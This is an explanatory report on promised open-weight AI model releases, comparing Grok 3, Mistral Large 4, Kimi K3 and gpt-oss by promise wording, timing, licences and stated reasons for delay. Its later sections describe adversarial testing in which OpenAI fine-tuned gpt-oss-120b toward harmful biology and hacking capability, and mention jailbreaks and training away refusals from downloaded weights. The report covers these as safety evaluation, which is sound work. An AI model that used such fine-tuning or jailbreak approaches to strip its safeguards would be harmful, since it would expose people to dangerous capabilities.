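# Promised open-weight AI models: delays, withheld releases and what they show about openness commitments

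## Open weights and how they are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Companies often announce such a release before the download exists, and some of the promised weights arrive late or never. In August 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, released the weights of Grok 2.5, called the model "open source" and promised the same for Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* gives the same timetable. About a year later, people on Reddit were still asking where the Grok 3 weights were, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. Judging such a case requires some knowledge of what a company releases when it publishes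 weights, and of how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a public download.

### What the files contain

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The architecture is the plan of that arithmetic, and the weights are the values used in it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as a layer of learned values on top of the architecture that lets the model turn an input into an output. Training starts from useless values and gradually adjusts them until the model reproduces the patterns in a vast body of text. The model no longer needs the text after that. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* points out that running a model, which engineers call inference, needs only the architecture and the weights, so anyone who has those files has a working model. It also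 notes that inference costs many orders of magnitude less than training.

A lab saves a model's weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Some checkpoints come from the middle of training, and a later one is the base model, which can only continue a text. Further training turns the base model into the end model, which follows instructions and refuses some of them. "The weights" of a named model are therefore a selection from these checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* page, for example, lists end-model weights but no base-model weights for Grok 2.5, which xAI published on Hugging Face (the main public host for models) under the name Grok 2.

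Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, shows how large these files can be. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, because Moonshot stores most of them in a compact four-bit format.

### What a download allows

The usual alternative to a download is API access. The user sends text to the company's servers, which run the model and return an answer. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that the parameters stay with the company. The company can log the traffic, set the price and close the user's account.

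An organization that runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send its text to anyone else, which matters to a hospital or a law firm. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples so that the weights change. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its R1 model at the start of 2025, the model did not answer questions about Tiananmen Square because it had been trained to follow Chinese content rules. According to Scott Logic, the American search company Perplexity trained the weights further and removed or reduced the bias. Some vendors sell fine-tuning through an API, but the altered model stays on their machines and under their terms.

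Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine how it is built. Kimi K3 has 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). While the model ran only on Moonshot's own services, outsiders did not know how many parameters it used per token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the number as undisclosed and estimated it at 50 billion. After the weights were published, Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, gave the number as 104 billion.

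A downloaded copy also keeps working if the vendor later withdraws access. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would end access to its models for Grok Build, a coding tool from Musk's SpaceX. The Korean reporter 송 (2026) describes in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회* how OpenAI dropped the plan on 2 December, after the two companies reached a new agreement. For some three months, the tool's access to those models depended on a negotiation that a developer using downloaded weights would not have needed.

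Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models and serving them to users. Its set-up guide for Kimi K3, titled *Kimi K3*, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and several machines for production traffic. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, which must hold all 1.56 terabytes of the model's weights at once. Only a few of the model's experts work at a time, but the next token may need any of the others. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis. Hyperstack had the model running on 32 older H100 chips eleven minutes after launching it. The chips cost $64 an hour at the discounted rate for capacity that the owner may reclaim, or roughly $46,000 a month if used around the clock. The figure comes from a vendor's tutorial, which shows that the model can run on those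 chips, but serving thousands of users would cost more.

In *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk calls K3 impractical to run locally. For most people, K3's publication means they can choose among hosting companies instead of relying on Moonshot alone. Companies do run smaller models on their own premises, such as IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer. But smaller models are less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla uses, and the best that fits on one server scores ten points below.

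### Open weights and open source

Musk used "open source" loosely, as many people do. In software, the term means that people can read, change and rebuild a program from its source code. Weights are closer to the finished program, because nobody can reconstruct the training data and procedure from them. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code for Grok 2 and no information about its data.

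Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide what the definition calls the preferred form for making modifications. This includes the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release training data that nobody may lawfully share, but they must describe it fully, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. For public data and data on sale, they must list where to get it.

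Hardly any well-known model meets this definition. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe. The ten criteria Mozilla prints beside this result come from the Initiative's older definition for software, but only the definition for AI contains the data requirement. Some models are fully open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of them, names OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM among those published with weights, data and code. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing weights without the rest "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he objects that people who download such a model cannot see its training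 data, and so cannot study, for instance, how the data shaped its cultural assumptions.

A licence sets the terms under which a lab lets others use a model's files, but a model counts as open-weight under any terms if anyone can download it. Lambert sorts licences into permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let people use, alter, sell and pass on the model if they keep the notice, and custom ones that add conditions. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, the lab also required companies selling inference to sign a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million. A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open-source AI. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence approved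 by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this alone does not mean they meet its AI definition.

It is uncertain how binding any of these terms are. RedMonk notes that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and open-source licences rely on copyright. Lambert says that courts have yet to test many of the custom conditions.

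### From the last training run to the download page

The first step in a release is choosing a checkpoint. Training a large model seldom has an obvious end, because the lab compares candidates, trains the best of them further, and may convert the weights to a smaller format. The release can stall here if no candidate is good enough, or if a better model is nearly ready and the old one no longer seems worth releasing. Once a lab sells a model through an API, it clearly has a working checkpoint, so unfinished training can explain unpublished weights only if the lab plans to publish a different version.

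Safety tests overlap with the end of training. Testers try to get the model to produce dangerous or abusive output, and the lab decides whether the results are acceptable. The results may lead to more training or a release in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It held back the full model, citing fears of misuse, and published larger and larger versions over nine months.

The developer must also choose a licence, and may not settle it until very late. When Moonshot began selling K3 through its own services in July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow, it had not yet disclosed the licence terms, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted. A company planning a product around K3 therefore knew the model's price and test scores, but not yet whether it would be allowed to sell anything built on the weights.

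The weights normally come with a model card, a document that describes the model, its test results and how to run it. The card for K3, which Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reproduces, opens with the parameter count, the architecture and how much text the model can take in (a million tokens), and links to a full technical report. Writing a card is a small job, but it depends on the other release tasks, so if the lab swaps the checkpoint late, it has to rerun the tests and correct the card.

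Software can also be an obstacle, though a less obvious one. Weights are unusable without a program, such as vLLM, that can run the model's architecture, and a new architecture needs new code. For K3 the hard part was caching. When two requests begin with the same text, a server saves work by reusing what it has already computed for the shared beginning. In ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, this cache has an entry for every token. K3's variant folds the past into a running state, so engineers have to save copies of the state at suitable points. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) explained that launch-day support can rarely be built in the few hours after an announcement, so the lab has to share details of the architecture early and let the engineers test real checkpoints. Moonshot did so, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced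 working support on the day the weights came out. Even then, users needed a special build of vLLM and recent Nvidia drivers. A lab that skips this cooperation can still upload its files on time, but few people will be able to use them.

The developer then uploads the weights. Moonshot started a countdown on Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page before any files were available, and with a little under two days left, 230 people had signed up to wait. Hosting companies were waiting too. Northflank told its customers that it could not deploy K3 yet because Moonshot had not released the required files, and planned a ready-made set-up for some time after 27 July. Moonshot released the files on the planned date. Uploading takes little effort, even for a model in 96 pieces like K3, so when everything else is ready and nothing appears, someone has usually yet to approve the release.

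### What a lab can take back

A lab can change any of this until it uploads the weights. After that it can delete the page, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working, because weights are just numbers and run without contacting the lab. Anyone who has them can also upload them somewhere else. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academics, but within about a week they had leaked and were widely available, according to Scott Logic. A model's size does little to prevent copying. Running K3 takes a rack of expensive chips, but its files fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, so people who could never run the model can still keep a copy.

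Licence terms do not give a lab technical control over weights that others have downloaded. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, according to Lambert. That may give Google a case in court against a user it can identify, but the files contain no mechanism for disabling the model. A lab also cannot repair a flaw in copies that others hold. It can only publish a corrected checkpoint and hope that people move to it. Much of the safety case for delay rests on this lack of control.

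A vendor that offers a model through an API can still replace the model without changing its name, add a filter, raise the price or turn customers away. Sometimes it has to turn them away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Governments can also force a vendor to shut off access. According to Stanford HAI, the US Commerce Department used an export-control order in 2026 to make Anthropic take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. If Anthropic had already published those weights, the order could have shut down the company's own service while every downloaded copy kept running.

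A lab that sells a model through an API can still publish the weights later, but once it does, it can never go back to being the only provider of that model.

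## What a release promise contains and when it counts as kept

Until a lab releases a model's weights, outsiders have only the lab's word that it will. Even after a release, it can be hard to judge whether the lab kept its promise. The French company Mistral opened its Large 4 model to API users on 6 October 2026 and published weights on 29 October. Its announcement gave a deadline of 31 October, but news coverage that day gave 27 October, so the release was two days early or two days late depending on the source. The published weights were also for a different version from the one people had first tried.

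Such disputes arise because a release promise has several terms, and a lab can be exact about one without specifying the others. The terms are which model and checkpoint will be released, by when, under what licence and on what conditions. It also matters who makes the promise.

### The six elements

Labs do not always name the model they promise. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an open-weight model in March 2025, he gave neither a name nor a size, so releasing almost any open-weight model that could reason would have kept the promise. OpenAI released two that August, under the name gpt-oss. Naming the model makes a promise more specific, but labs often use the same name for related models. Musk promised Grok 3, for example, and xAI had also launched a smaller Grok 3 mini. If xAI published only the mini version, people could reasonably disagree about whether Musk had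 kept his promise.

It is easy to overlook which checkpoint a release promise covers. "The weights" could mean the version on the API, a later one, a base model or a compressed copy. Most users will welcome a later and better version, but a company that spent weeks testing the preview has to test again, and a researcher who measured something through the API cannot check it on the published files. A lab could make clear which version it is promising by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day of the preview. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so people could later check whether the download matches the promised version.

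Promises about timing range from a stated hope to an exact date. "We hope to publish the weights" can hardly be proved false, because a lab can still hope to publish however long it takes. "Soon" suggests a release is coming but gives no date after which outsiders can call it late. Altman's "in the coming months" sets a vague limit, and Musk's "in about 6 months" pointed to February 2026, give or take a few weeks. "By the end of the month" sets a firm deadline, and "on 27 October" names the exact day. The verb matters as much as the date. "Will publish soon" commits a lab to a release without naming a day, but a lab that "plans to" publish on 27 October can still change its plan.

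Labs often do not mention the licence when they promise a release, as with Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. For some readers, the licence matters most. A company that wants to sell access to a model, for example, gains little from an on-time release if the licence forbids this. Readers cannot infer the terms from words such as "open" and "open source", because labs use them for both permissive and restrictive licences.

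A lab may state the conditions for a release explicitly. Musk said in February 2025 that xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature and stable. Nobody outside xAI could tell when that was, so the condition gave the company as much freedom as "soon" would have. A condition that outsiders can observe, such as the launch of a successor, leaves the lab less freedom. Labs also leave some conditions unstated. If a lab announces a release date together with a period of safety testing, readers will assume that a bad enough result would stop the release, but they usually do not know what result that would be.

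Promises also differ in who makes them and where. A post on a company's website is the company's own statement, and anyone can check its wording. An executive's reply on social media may be a quick remark that nobody else at the company has seen. It can still matter if the executive can order the release, as Musk can at xAI. When a company briefs reporters, they relay its statements in their own words and can make a plan sound like a commitment.

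### Slip and API-only interval

Two measures of delay are easy to confuse. The slip is the time between the promised date and the day the weights can be downloaded. The API-only interval is the time between a model's launch through an API and the publication of its weights. Both end on the same day, but they start from different ones:

API-only interval = planned wait + slip

The planned wait is the time from the API launch to the promised date. Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights by 31 October, a planned wait of 25 days. It published them on 29 October, so the slip was minus two days and the API-only interval was 23 days. If one takes 27 October as the promised date, the planned wait was 21 days and the slip was plus two days. The API-only interval is 23 days on either reading of the promise.

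The slip helps show how reliable a lab's dates are, which matters to anyone who has booked hardware or scheduled a product around them. During the API-only interval, the lab controls all access to the model, so it can set prices, log use and withdraw access. A lab can reduce its slip by promising a later date, without releasing the weights any sooner. A lab that launches an API and promises nothing has no slip, however long people wait for the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, was late with gpt-oss but had never sold it through an API beforehand, so it had a slip but an API-only interval of zero.

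Calculating a delay requires a promised date, and many promises do not give one. A fair rule is to use the last day the wording allows. "By the end of October" means 31 October, "in about 6 months" gives only a rough date, and "soon" gives no date from which to calculate a delay. Whether a release counts as late can depend on which date is used. In June 2025 Altman said gpt-oss would come later that summer, and on 11 July he said that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed more time. The release on 5 August was about three weeks late by the July plan but on time by the June wording.

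The end date of a delay should be the day on which a member of the public can download a complete set of files. A blog post announcing the release or a model page with a countdown is not enough. Access by application is not enough either, so Meta's offer of the first LLaMA weights to academics did not make that model open-weight.

### Mistral Large 4

In its launch post, Mistral described Large 4 as having a trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time, and wrote, "We will release the weights by the end of the month." The name of the model published on Hugging Face ends in "1T-A52B", which suggests 52 billion active parameters. It is the same model, but the active parameters are counted differently. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4* that the higher figure includes the embeddings and the output layer, the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back.

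Until the release, Mistral also gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a less restricted variant, which it described as the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Mistral did not explain whether the variant had different weights or only looser filters around the same ones. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), whose title uses Mistral's nickname for the model, notes that the variant is not part of the open release. Leaving it out did not break a promise, because Mistral had never offered it to the public.

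#### The date

Mistral's post gave the end of October as the deadline, and press reports gave the date as 27 October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company "plans" to publish the weights that day, after about three weeks of testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe’s Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China’s lead*, wrote that the weights "will be available" then. Franzen had seen company materials and interviewed Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, so the date very probably came from Mistral. During the preview, Mistral's documentation listed the weights as "Coming soon". Developers could therefore have found a vague promise, a deadline and an exact day for the same release within one month.

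Mistral announced the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October, and the files appear to have been available to download that day. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, reports that they were already on Hugging Face. Cornelißen's article of the following day also places them there and quotes the licence file in the model's repository. Hugging Face published a post welcoming the model, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026), on its own blog on 29 October. Unsloth's converted copy for other software, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, was online by the same day. Unsloth needed the weights to make that copy, but a company that prepares such copies may get the files before the public does.

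The main Hugging Face listing reportedly still read "Upcoming release" after the announcement and gave the date as 31 October, which conflicts with a release on 29 October. Since 31 October was the last day Mistral's post allowed, the notice was most likely a placeholder left over from before the release, or the page was an old copy. The repository's file history would be better evidence than the banner, but a lab can upload files to a private repository and make it public later, so an upload date shows only the earliest day the public could have had them. The evidence for 29 October is good, but it doesn't include a record of someone outside Mistral completing the download that day.

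Mistral met its own deadline, and Maier and Cornelißen both judge the release to have been on schedule. But it came two days after the date Mistral had apparently given reporters. The company's own post should count for more in judging whether it kept its promise, since Mistral chose the wording and published it. Still, someone who had booked machines for 27 October because of the news reports would have paid for two idle days.

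#### The checkpoint

On 29 October Mistral released what it called an "improved" Large 4 after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral had hinted at this in its launch post, writing that the model was still improving rapidly. It was more explicit with the press: according to Franzen, it said it would use the preview period to continue training and tune the final checkpoint, and Stanciuc reported that it expected the scores to change.

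The largest published gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding work. The preview scored 28.3% and the released version 41%, with 30% fewer output tokens. Mistral also replaced the setting that turned reasoning off with "low", so users now choose between low, medium and high reasoning. A developer who had built a fast service on the old setting would have to adapt it. The average refusal rate on harmful cyber requests rose from 95% to 97%.

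Other figures make the improvement look less uniform. In its launch post, Mistral reported that the preview scored 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. That is the average of the three test results Mistral listed beside it: 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. The released version scored 48%. If the index is still a plain average of the same three tests, a gain of 13 points on Terminal-Bench means that the other two scores fell by about 18 points combined. The model may have got worse at those tasks, but it is at least as likely that the measurements differ, because Artificial Analysis ran the preview privately on a test set-up it had not yet launched.

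The released version may also do slightly worse on cybersecurity. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws. Stanciuc gives the released version 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which appears to be the same test. The three-point difference may be noise, but people who chose Large 4 for its preview scores have no guarantee that the download will do as well on every test.

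None of this breaks the promise, since Mistral never committed to publishing the preview version and had told reporters that it would change. However, the launch post alone didn't make clear which version of the model Mistral would release.

#### The licence

People had some reason to expect generous terms for Large 4, because Mistral had released its predecessor, Large 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025 (Mistral, 2025). The documentation for Large 4 at first listed the licence as "Coming soon", while Franzen reported that Mistral would probably use a custom one. The documentation now lists the model under a custom licence, "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight", whose name appeared when Mistral released the weights.

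Cornelißen gives the fullest account of the terms, a short adaptation of the MIT licence that lets people use, alter, further train and pass on the model, commercially or not, as long as they include the licence notice. A company needs a separate licence from Mistral if it offers "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access through an API or hosted endpoint with substantial control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Without one, a firm may still run Large 4 internally as a coding assistant or sell software in which the model performs a particular function, but it may not sell open-ended access to the model.

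The licence does not define how much freedom to write prompts amounts to "meaningful control over the inputs", so a company selling a general-purpose chat product would do well to ask Mistral first. It is also unclear who needs the extra licence. In Maier's summary, a company needs it to offer Large 4 as a service, but in Cornelißen's reading, a company that runs a model-hosting business, directly or through an affiliate, needs it for any commercial use of Large 4. On that reading, a cloud provider that hosts only other companies' models would still need the extra licence to build Large 4 into its own product.

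Readers can learn little about such terms from the phrase "modified MIT". Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which the company used for an earlier model, withholds all rights from any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Large 4 licence has no revenue limit, so a large bank that could not have used the earlier model under that licence can run Large 4 on its own machines without asking. However, a small hosting start-up that was free to offer the earlier model needs Mistral's permission to offer Large 4. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require an agreement only from hosting companies above a revenue threshold.

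Mistral made no promise about the licence, so it did not break one. But the terms are narrower than those of Large 3, and hosting companies, including European ones, could not have known from the launch post that they would need a contract.

The restriction also limits what changes when the API-only period ends, because other companies need Mistral's permission to host the model. Even so, OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft were offering Large 4 by 30 October, according to Cornelißen. By then Mistral's own price had fallen from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens since the start of the preview. The new competition, the more efficient checkpoint or the end of the preview may have contributed to the cut.

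#### Conditions and speaker

Mistral attached no condition to the release. In its launch post, it said tests with outside partners would take place "until then", but it named no result that would stop or postpone publication. Maier reports that during the tests and preview, Mistral observed some misuse of the model for cyberattacks in live traffic and is adjusting its guardrails. The company still released the weights and, according to Cornelißen, plans to tighten the protections over the coming months. Mistral kept its promise, but outsiders cannot tell whether any finding would have led it to delay the release.

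Mistral made the main promise on its own website in its firmest wording, "we will" with a deadline, which makes this case unusually easy to judge. The weaker points were the exact day, the custom licence and the plan to replace the checkpoint, which Mistral disclosed only to the press or not at all.

In the same launch post, Mistral said it would share more about the architecture, further benchmarks and its post-training methods as it worked towards the release. It published new benchmarks, and the model card describes the architecture. It had yet to publish a detailed technical report when it released the weights.

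### Five promises side by side

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed a similar pattern on a shorter schedule. The company launched it on 23 October 2026, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). Cornelißen reported a week later that the weights would follow by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) gives 4 November as their release date.

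| Model | Promise | Promised date | Weights date | Slip | API-only interval | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Company post, October 2026: "by the end of the month" | 31 October 2026 (press: 27 October) | 29 October 2026 | 2 days early (press date: 2 days late) | 23 days | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight; hosting companies need a separate licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | None | Under 4 weeks | Custom; larger hosting companies need an agreement |
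| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 4 November 2026 | None | 12 days | Not confirmed |
| gpt-oss | Altman, July 2025: had planned to launch "next week" | Week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | Musk, August 2025: "in about 6 months" | About February 2026 | None a year after the promise | About 6 months by August 2026, and growing | Running since April 2025 | None named |

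In all three releases that arrived on or before the deadline, the lab was already selling the model and promised the weights within weeks, so it had a working checkpoint and little time to change its mind. Musk also promised the weights of a model that xAI already sold, but half a year ahead, which was long enough for the company's plans and product line to change. Five well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and they weren't chosen at random. They do suggest checking how long the planned wait is, and whether customers are already using the model, before giving much weight to how confident the announcement sounds.

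## Reasons labs give for late weights

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. Altman attributed the June delay to a research success and the July delay to safety tests. Reflection AI, a New York start-up that set out in October 2025 to publish open-weight models, took a year to release its first and said little about why. Both companies eventually released their models, so outsiders can compare their statements during the delays with the finished models and accompanying documents.

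### Evidence for each reason

Labs that explain a delay usually cite safety testing, further improvement, a shortage of computing power for training, or legal or government review. They rarely admit that the model scored badly, that a rival has just launched a better one, or that they want to remain the only seller of API access. If any of these is the real reason, an outsider should be able to find some sign of it.

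| Reason | What an outsider should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Safety testing | Published tests of the released model, with dates, and a changed model if the tests found a problem |
| Further improvement | Higher scores than an earlier version got on the same tests |
| Lack of compute | Dated contracts for chips, then a training run that fits those dates |
| Legal or government review | A named rule or agency, or a late change to the licence |
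| Weak results | No comparison with the obvious rivals, and low scores from independent testers |
| A rival's launch | A delay announced just after the launch, and a release aimed at the rival's model |
| API revenue | A model on sale throughout the delay, with weights only once the lab has something better to sell |

Safety testing is an easy reason to give for a delay, because few people object to it and outsiders can't check it until the lab publishes results. When Thinking Machines Lab published its Inkling model in July 2026, it also previewed a smaller one, Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Even published results would not establish that testing caused a delay, because labs test most models before release. Outsiders would also need dates, or evidence that the lab did more testing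 than it had planned.

Outsiders can check a lab's claim that a model has improved only if they can compare the release with an earlier version. Mistral's customers could do this because they had used the preview of Large 4 for three weeks.

A shortage of compute can delay weights only if the lab needs the chips for training or testing. Moonshot ran so short of capacity to serve Kimi K3 that it turned away subscribers, but Scientific American reported that the company still planned to release the weights by 27 July. A release could ease the shortage, because other companies can host a published model and take over some of the demand.

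Government review tends to leave public documents. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the White House finalized an exemption in August 2026 for American open-weight models from security reviews before release. An American lab that blamed such a review for a later delay would have to explain why the exemption did not apply. Internal legal review is harder to observe, because a company's lawyers may worry about the training data or the licence for weeks without anyone outside hearing of it.

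A rival's launch is especially easy to mistake for the reason behind a delay, because launches are so frequent. In October 2026, Mistral launched Large 4 on the 6th and published its weights on the 29th, Meta and Reflection published open weights on the 15th and 16th, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 23rd. Any delay announced that month would have fallen within a week of a competitor's release, whatever its cause.

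### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. At the end of January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Altman whether that would change. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone there agreed and it was "not our current highest priority" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

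Two months later it had become a higher priority. On 31 March Altman announced a "powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning", as Fast Company's *An OpenAI ‘open’ model shows how much the company—and AI—has changed* reports. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised it "in the coming months". In a statement that Willison also quotes, Lightcap said the reason was demand from start-ups and developers who wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep control of their data.

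OpenAI had little to release at that point. More than three weeks after the announcement, TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming ‘open’ AI model best-in-class* (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, was leading work on the model, which was "in the very early stages". Altman nevertheless repeated the promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp.

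#### The two delays

OpenAI had planned to publish its open-weight model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June, Altman wrote on X that people should "expect it later this summer but not june". He said the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", which would be "very very worth the wait" but needed "a bit longer". He did not say what the team had done.

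A month later, on 10 July, The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) relayed a report from The Verge that the model was due the following week, was about as capable as OpenAI's o3-mini, and would be available on Microsoft's Azure and Hugging Face. The next day Altman confirmed the planned launch but postponed it. In a post that Gizmodo reproduces, he wrote that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and "we are not yet sure how long it will take us." He added that weights, once published, "can't be pulled back." Clark called the model "phenomenal" but also warned that it "can't be deprecated."

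OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, keeping its revised promise of "later this summer". It also kept its original promise, since four months is a fair reading of "the coming months". In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi likewise concluded that OpenAI had delayed for a bit and then delivered.

#### What developers suspected

Many developers did not believe the safety explanation. Moonshot had released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on the day of Altman's July post, and several commenters in the Hacker News thread *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (martinald, 2025) linked the delay to K2. One guessed that OpenAI's results were worse than K2's, and another that the company was using the time to raise its benchmark scores. Others thought OpenAI was making late changes to compete with xAI's new Grok 4, or avoiding a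 launch close to Grok 4's. In June, Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* had already suggested that pressure to match other companies' open models might have caused the first delay.

Before releasing weights, a lab has to find out what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals, and the result can decide whether the lab should publish at all. Some commenters argued that safety work on open weights is just for show and that no serious engineer would delay a release for it, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. This is a good objection to spending three weeks on teaching a model to refuse, but it doesn't apply to testing what the model can do without refusals.

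There was also a rumour that OpenAI had found a big issue with the model just before release. Yuchen Jin, an AI developer quoted by Gizmodo, had heard this but would not name the cause, which Jin called absurd. Jin had also heard that the model was much smaller than K2 but "super powerful". Gizmodo took the rumoured issue to mean that OpenAI might have to retrain the model, which could push the launch towards the autumn.

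#### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI released the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) with the weights, and it describes tests of the kind the sceptics had overlooked. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to do harm in biology and in hacking, then measured its capabilities. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, dates the idea to the preparations for training gpt-oss, so OpenAI did not come up with the tests in July as an excuse for the delay.

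METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's method, which the company had tried on an older model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI took these and other reviewers' comments into account when it ran the tests on gpt-oss-120b. For example, METR had asked for training data closer to one of the biology tests, in which the model has to spot mistakes in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added a set of protocols with deliberate errors. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight in its own table, probably because it considers one only partly addressed.

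OpenAI did run additional tests, and they went beyond what it had first designed. It is less certain that they caused the July delay, because METR's account gives no dates for the work. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. It could have done the work in the 16 business days between Altman's post and the release, but also in the weeks after the June delay. If OpenAI ran the tests after 11 July, it had been a week away from releasing the model without them.

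METR's review was not fully independent either, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI approved the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore know that the model passed, but not how close it came to failing.

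OpenAI never published the version it had meant to release in July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests changed the model. The training safety measures described in the model card are not evidence of a late change either. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the training text, which it must have done before the main training run. It later taught the models to refuse illicit requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the refusals), but that is a normal part of turning a base model into a finished one.

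The model card does not rule out the rumoured retraining either. According to the card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about nine days with 10,000 chips, so OpenAI could have retrained the model from scratch and still had two weeks for tests. But the only evidence that it did is Jin's unnamed source.

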